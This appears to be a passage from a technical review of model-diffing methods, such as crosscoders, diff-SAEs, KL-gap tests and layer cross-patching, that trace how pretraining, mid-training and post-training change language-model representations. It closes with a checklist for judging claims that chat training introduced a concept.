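One Pythia latent detects the word fragment "ans", as in "vans". Its relative indirect effects, normalized to sum to 1, are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens (the total is 1.01 because of rounding). The latent mattered most at the earliest checkpoint, and its effect at the end was less than a third as large. The effect of a latent for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", grew over the same checkpoints, with values of 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82. The study describes a general shift from detecting particular fragments to detecting grammatical categories.

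The shares don't show how large the effects are, since effects that were all a hundred times smaller would give the same triplet. Taking absolute values also hides whether a latent helped at one checkpoint and hurt at another, so researchers should report the original effects alongside the shares.

As a check, the study removed the most important latents one at a time. For Pythia at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the measured effects on three agreement tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.96 with relative indirect effects, but at only 0.69 to 0.84 with relative decoder norms. Relative indirect effects should have some advantage here, because they estimate the effect of removal. For OLMo at 4 billion and 33 billion tokens, relative decoder norms did about as well as relative indirect effects.

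### Reconstruction quality

The same study measured what a crosscoder misses by replacing each checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose.

| Model | Checkpoints (training tokens) | Rise in loss at each |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion, 4 billion | 0.05, 0.18 |
| Pythia 1B | 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.15, 0.48 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
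| OLMo 1B | 4 billion, 33 billion | 0.14, 0.21 |
| OLMo 1B | 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.16, 0.35 |
| OLMo 1B | 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |

On the usual logarithmic scale, a rise of 0.54 means the probability of the actual next token falls to about 58% of its former value on average. The study reports that reconstruction gets somewhat worse as checkpoints are further apart. More latents are also never active. OLMo's crosscoder had no such latents for the checkpoints at 2 billion and 4 billion tokens, but 425 out of 16,384 for those at 33 billion and 3 trillion.

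However, distance between checkpoints may not be the main cause of the higher losses. Pythia's checkpoint at 4 billion tokens did slightly better when paired with the distant one at 286 billion (0.15) than with the nearby one at 1 billion (0.18). The largest rises occur at the most heavily trained checkpoints, which predict text better to begin with, so their loss has more room to rise. Adding a third checkpoint worsened reconstruction of the last one in all three model families. If a chat model is the last stage in a comparison, it may therefore be the least well reconstructed.

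### Four checkpoints from pretraining to chat

No published crosscoder appears to span both mid-training and post-training. Ge and colleagues list post-training among the settings where their method is still untested. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* trained one crosscoder on a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with reinforcement learning. But both versions came directly from the base, so they are not successive stages, and the comparison includes no checkpoint from before mid-training.

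The necessary checkpoints exist. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists public checkpoints after each stage of post-training for OLMo 2 7B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 2 1B is convenient for a first attempt because it has a single path through mid-training. Researchers would train one crosscoder on four checkpoints: the last one before mid-training, the base model, the one after supervised fine-tuning and the final chat model. They would run all four on the same mix of web text and conversations.

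The table shows how to interpret the results, using invented lengths divided by each latent's maximum.

| Before mid-training | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final chat model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | taught in mid-training |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | begun in mid-training, strengthened in post-training |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 | learned earlier, strengthened in post-training |
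| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | taught in supervised fine-tuning |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | taught in mid-training, then dropped or replaced |

The second row repeats the earlier example of "the user wants a short answer" and adds a value for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the later increase happens during that stage, which comparing only the base and final models couldn't show. A rise during mid-training isn't necessarily caused by the dialogue in it.

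A replacement should normally appear as two latents, one whose course matches the last row and one whose course matches the row above it. Both should respond to similar situations, such as the start of an assistant's reply. If they are active on exactly the same tokens, the crosscoder may merge them into one latent whose direction rotates during training, as happened in Pythia around step 1,000, so researchers should also compare each latent's directions between neighbouring checkpoints.

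The cut-offs used for pairs of models don't work for a series of checkpoints. A concept that appears in supervised fine-tuning and stays has about half of its total length in each of the last two checkpoints, so the cut-offs wouldn't assign it to either one alone. The full sequence of lengths is easier to interpret than any single score.

Relative indirect effects could also show how much the model uses a latent at each stage. For refusal, the score could compare the probability of an opening such as "Sure" with that of "I can't". If a latent for harmful requests reached full length in the base model but had little effect on this score until after supervised fine-tuning, that would suggest that the base model already represented such requests and post-training linked this representation to refusal.

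### What can distort the result

All the checkpoints share one dictionary. The argument that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made for pairs of models should apply even more strongly here. Including a concept present at all four checkpoints reduces the error at each of them, while including one found only in the base reduces it only there. A dialogue concept that mid-training adds and fine-tuning soon removes is therefore among the most likely to be left out of the dictionary.

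The L1 penalty can also make a concept appear to arrive later than it did. Suppose shrinkage reduces each length in the table's second row by 0.7. The lengths become 0, 0, 0.20 and 0.30, or 0, 0, 0.67 and 1.00 after rescaling, so the concept appears to arrive in supervised fine-tuning. *Crosscoding Through Time* used this penalty. Ge and colleagues used one that levels off for strong contributions, which should reduce the problem, but it is still steep near zero and could suppress weak contributions.

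Latent decoupling can make one concept look like two, with the second replacing the first. This would happen if the crosscoder used one latent for the concept at the first two checkpoints and another at the last two. Nearly parallel directions for the two latents would be a warning sign. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw very active latents split this way, even with their different penalty.

Growth in the activations' overall size can make every concept look stronger. He et al. apply their crosscoder to output weights instead of activations, and avoid a similar problem by centring and scaling each checkpoint's data before training. Their choice of checkpoints also changed the result. In Pythia 1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed, but only 0.02% did so when the crosscoder was trained without the checkpoints before step 256.

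Because the checkpoints share one set of strengths, the lengths may also miss cases where post-training made the model use a concept in new situations. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* addresses this with a method called the swap readout. Its crosscoder covers a student model before and after training, plus the teacher. To find which latents one version of the student uses, the researchers put that version's activation into both student inputs and keep the teacher's input fixed. In one setting, a latent for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after training, although its directions for the two versions were nearly identical.

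For four checkpoints, researchers could put one checkpoint's activation into all four inputs and repeat this for each checkpoint. This may be less reliable than it was for the student, whose activations before and after training differed by only 7–12% of their length, because a checkpoint from before mid-training probably differs more from a chat model.

Memory and computing requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For models with a billion weights, *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates six hours on one A100 GPU for a pair of checkpoints and twelve for a triplet. Using four checkpoints of a small model should be feasible, but using dozens from a large one would be impractical for most groups.

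Finally, the result describes only one order of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that a single order can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages, so it compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. Similarly, a concept might grow during supervised fine-tuning only because the model had already been trained on dialogue in mid-training.

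### Splitting post-training into its stages

A less demanding option is to measure a few chosen concepts after each stage of post-training. Sun, Conmy and Engels did this for values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. Comparing only the base and final models would show the net change but could miss both movements. For example, a value that rose from 0.20 to 0.80 and then fell to 0.25 (invented numbers) would seem to have hardly changed.

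The researchers could also partly predict the changes during preference training from the data alone. They measured how far activation differences on the training examples extended along directions that represent values. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. But most of the change came from the model becoming less likely to refuse, so the method may have been detecting refusal instead of many separate values.

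Other stage-by-stage measurements suggest that the largest change happens during supervised fine-tuning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the direction that best separates tests from ordinary use in Olmo models. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 in the larger one. The base model therefore already had a related representation, but without an earlier checkpoint we can't tell whether it came from mid-training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt 194 times out of 400 before supervised fine-tuning, 58 times after it, and 48 times at the end of training.

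Smaller training steps can still have distinct effects. Savianto, in *OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, compared the checkpoints just before and after the first round of reinforcement learning. The latents that changed most were about twice as selective for reasoning as those that changed least, while post-training as a whole showed the opposite pattern. This is a small project on one model, but it suggests that comparing only the base and final models can hide the effects of a late stage. A group limited to two-model crosscoders could train one for supervised fine-tuning and another for everything after it, then match their latents by direction and by the text that activates them.

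## Checking the list of latents against behaviour

Using BatchTopK crosscoders, Minder and colleagues found 134 chat-only latents for Gemma 2 2B but only 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. Post-training may have changed the Llama model less, or the crosscoder may have missed more of the change. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed about half of the known changes, and allowing twice as many active latents didn't help. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to measure how differently the base and chat models behave and how much of that difference the latents account for.

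### The KL test

The template-token experiment restored the chat model's activations on certain tokens. In the main version of the test, Minder and colleagues instead add the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of latents, S, to the base model's activations before running the chat model's remaining layers:

h_S = h_base + Σ f_j d_j,chat (summed over the latents in S)

They then calculate the KL divergence of this hybrid's next-token probabilities from the chat model's:

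D_S = Σ p_hybrid log(p_hybrid / p_chat)

The sum covers every possible next token, and the researchers average the result over the tokens of the reply. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 90% and "The" 10%. If the hybrid gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the hybrid gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

With no latents added, the divergence is the unrepaired gap, D_none. The share of it that a set of latents closes is

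share closed = 1 − D_S / D_none

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. Before any repair, the gap between the base and chat models is 0.482 over full responses and 1.69 over the first nine tokens measured, which is the baseline from the template-token experiment. The two models therefore differ most at the start of a reply, where the first words determine whether the model answers, refuses or asks for more information.

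The researchers replaced the base model's share of every latent with the chat model's, so that shared concepts didn't count twice. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens, leaving gaps of about 0.20 and 0.37.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, even though the L1 crosscoder's chat-only list is over twenty times as long. The length of the list is evidently a poor measure of how much of the behaviour a crosscoder captures.

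The ranking of the latents is more informative. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences and split them into a top and a bottom half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative norm difference did not identify the latents that closed more of the gap, but ranking by latent scaling did. The top half of the BatchTopK ranking contains 1,588 latents, nearly twelve times as many as the chat-only band, so much of this effect may come from latents that someone examining only that band would miss.

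### What the dictionary leaves out

The researchers also added only the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full responses, this error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, it closed less than half as much as the reconstruction, so the crosscoder captures how a reply begins much better than how it continues.

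A diff-SAE, which is trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations, leaves out less than a crosscoder does. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* found that the diff-SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' behaviour and its reconstruction error closed 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed about 60%. With only strongly chat-specific latents, the diff-SAE closed roughly 40–60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model levelled off at 10–20%.

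The diff-SAE had many more such latents, which could have explained its lead. But a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% of the gap using the strictest selection of latents, 55% using a looser selection and 82% using all 2,304.

The 88% and 30% can add up to more than 100% because they aren't shares of a whole. Suppose the divergence grows with the square of the difference that remains. A reconstruction that supplies half of the difference leaves a quarter of the divergence, so it closes 75% of the divergence. The error supplies the other half and also closes 75%. A study should report both figures, because a high figure for the reconstruction doesn't guarantee a low one for the error.

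### Using the test when the base model has seen dialogue

Training a base model on dialogue may shrink the unrepaired gap, so researchers should report the size of that gap as well as the share of it that the latents close. The table shows three invented cases, each with ten chat-specific latents.

| Unrepaired gap | After adding the ten latents | After using all latents | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
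| 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | the models already behave alike on this text |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.40 | the dictionary misses most of the change |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.08 | the dictionary captures the change, but mostly in latents outside the list |

Percentages alone would be misleading. The ten latents close 25% of the gap in the first case and 10% in the third, but the reduction in the third is five times as large (0.05 against 0.01). We would also expect the third case if post-training mainly strengthened concepts that the base model had learned from dialogue.

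A small unrepaired gap has three other possible explanations. One is that the chat model differs from the base model mainly in its later layers. The hybrid already contains those layers, so the gap reflects only changes made before the layer where the researchers join the two models. Measuring the divergence between the two complete models would test this. If their divergence is 0.60 and the hybrid's is 0.04, most of the change is in later layers and the crosscoder is at the wrong layer.

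A rare change also has little effect on the average divergence, which is measured in nats. If post-training changed the replies to one request in a thousand by 2 nats per token, the average would rise by only 0.002 nats per token. Researchers can look for such changes by examining the tokens with the highest divergence one at a time.

*SAE on activation differences* runs this check on a reply in which Gemma's chat model declines an inappropriate request. At one token, the chat model writes "you", while the base model gives a quotation mark a probability of 99%. The base model translated the offending phrase in 92% of its continuations from the quotation mark and 71% of its continuations from "you". Adding a single diff-SAE latent halved the divergence at that token.

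Template tokens account for about half of Gemma's gap, so the gap could be much smaller in a plain layout. Researchers should measure it with and without the template.

### Where in the network the models differ

Middle-layer comparisons may miss a good deal, because instruction tuning seems to have large effects late in the network. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, converts the activation at each layer into a next-token prediction, as if the network ended there, and measures its divergence from the model's own final prediction:

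convergence gap at layer l = KL(p_l ‖ p_final)

Zhou compared six pairs of base and chat models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In every pair, the chat model's prediction settled later. This could happen simply if the chat model ended up more certain, so Zhou matched tokens by how certain the final predictions were. The chat models' late gap was still larger by 0.425 nats, or 0.762 with a readout trained separately for each layer.

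The chat template accounts for part of the effect. When Zhou ran the same text through the models, the chat models' late gap exceeded the base models' by 1.181 with the template and by 0.549 without it.

Swapping parts of the network shows which layers matter most. Zhou replaced MLPs, the components that process each token separately, in the five pairs other than DeepSeek. Putting the base model's late MLPs into the chat model reduced the late gap by 0.51, compared with 0.23 for middle MLPs and 0.10 for early ones. The reverse swap is weaker evidence because it raised the base model's gap by 0.34 at first, but by only 0.07 in a rerun, with an interval that included zero.

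The swap also changed Gemma 3 4B's replies. On prompts that call for an assistant's manner, a blind judge preferred the intact chat model to the version with the base model's late MLPs in 94.7% of comparisons. Accuracy on small sets of factual and reasoning questions showed no similar drop. The swapped layers begin just after the middle of the network, so a crosscoder trained only at the middle layer would miss whatever they add.

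A late change may still depend on earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests this with first-divergence cross-patching. Zhou gives both models the same prompt and lets them write until they prefer different next tokens. Each network is then cut at about 60% of its depth, and each early part runs with each late part, which makes four combinations. For each one, Zhou measures the margin m, the score of the chat model's preferred token minus that of the base model's. The effect of switching to the chat model's late layers is

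Δ_base = m(base early, chat late) − m(base early, base late)

Δ_chat = m(chat early, chat late) − m(chat early, base late)

and the interaction is Δ_chat − Δ_base. Over five pairs of models, the effect averaged 0.759 after the base model's early layers and 2.439 after the chat model's, for an interaction of 1.680. The chat model's late layers therefore have less than a third of their usual effect when they work from the base model's activations.

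This isn't true of all post-training. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, raise the margin on maths prompts by 3.430 when they follow the base model's early layers and by 3.275 when they follow OpenMath2's own. The base model's early layers evidently already provided what those late layers use.

A controlled experiment by Zhou suggests when this happens. Zhou trained copies of two base models to answer in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. Some copies learned to respond to ordinary instructions and others to meaningless codes such as "DAX", but the target answers were identical. The codes raised the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen3 4B and by 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. If training on dialogue has taught a base model to recognise requests, post-training should likewise have less to change in its early layers. Cross-patching two base models that differ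 only in their dialogue training data would test this.

### Comparing what the models write

The simplest check is to compare the models' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to do this, using replies to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and the researchers group the descriptions into general hypotheses. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the replies, and the researchers look for features that are active more often on one model's text.

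The two methods predicted differences on 500 new prompts about equally well. The language model's hypotheses were more general. For instance, one hypothesis was that a model "uses tables", where the autoencoder method picked out pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model method detected that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice wrote shorter replies, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

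A crosscoder may still add something despite this result. The autoencoder had no access to the compared models' activations, and the pairs were fine-tuned chat models and product revisions, not base and chat models. Both methods also missed a planted change, a Gemma model's hidden assumption that the user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave this assumption much chance to appear, and it appeared in fewer than 7% of the replies to those prompts. A method with access to activations could plausibly have found it.

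Kempf and colleagues also examined the tokens on which two models disagreed most, relative to their uncertainty. The differences were mostly in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. A large KL divergence can therefore come from trivial differences, so researchers need to read the replies before deciding that a dictionary has missed something important.

Comparing outputs can also separate new behaviour from strengthened behaviour. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 pairs of base and chat models asked for a random whole number, calculating the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. The base models chose multiples of 10 at 0.92 to 1.12 times the rate expected from an even spread, and the chat models at 0.00 to 0.12 times that rate, so avoiding round numbers is new. Avoidance of the lowest and highest numbers only became stronger, since the base models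 already chose them 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the others and the chat models almost never chose them.

Even the first result concerns a behaviour rather than a concept, since a base model can represent round numbers without avoiding them. The prompt layouts also differed. The base models were given two worked examples, while the chat models were given their template and a reply that began with "Answer:".

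### Whether the results track dialogue exposure

If dialogue in the base model's training data made the base and chat models more alike, model families with more dialogue in that data should show smaller differences between the two. The table adds a measure from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which compares how much base and chat models' samples differ from a probability distribution the models were told to sample from.

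| Family | Known instruction data in the base | Fall in late gap after the MLP swap | Cross-patching interaction | Extra sampling error in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Flan, in mid-training | 0.14 | 1.85 | – |
| Qwen2.5 | disclosed for Qwen2, not for Qwen2.5 | – | 1.30 (32B) | 0.34 (7B) |
| Qwen3 4B | unconfirmed | 1.02 | 1.46 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not stated | 0.29 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
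| Mistral 7B | unknown | 0.27 | 2.53 | 0.26 |

There is no consistent pattern across the model families. OLMo 2 has the smallest fall in the late gap but the second-largest interaction. Qwen2.5 has a small interaction but the largest increase in sampling error, though it is the only family for which Zhou and the sampling study used different model sizes.

Differences in post-training could easily hide any effect of dialogue. Zhou also measured seven models made from the same Llama 3.1 8B base, so all seven had the same exposure to dialogue before post-training. Their interactions ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tülu 3 model, a wider range than across the five families. Within the Tülu 3 series, the interaction rose from 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning to 1.73 after preference training. The sampling error in OLMo 2 also grew at every stage of post-training. A family's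 score on these measures therefore doesn't indicate how much dialogue its base model was trained on.

### A checklist for claims that chat training "introduced" a concept

If the answer to one of these questions is missing, "strengthened" or "used in new situations" may describe the result better than "introduced".

1. Which checkpoint did the researchers compare with the chat model, and did post-training start from it?
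2. What had that checkpoint seen? Look for instruction data in its documentation and for a measurement from before mid-training.
3. Did the researchers use latent scaling, especially with an L1 crosscoder, and do they report the ratios?
4. Does the latent still look new in a layout that the base model can read?
5. Did they look for the latent's direction in the base model on other text, where it might already be in use?
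6. Does adding or removing the latent change the model's replies more than a random direction of the same size does?
7. How large is the unrepaired gap, and how much of it do the listed latents, the whole dictionary and the error each close?
8. Does the base model show the behaviour weakly when it gets a suitable prompt?
9. Does the latent reappear when the researchers train the dictionary again, and did they examine later layers?
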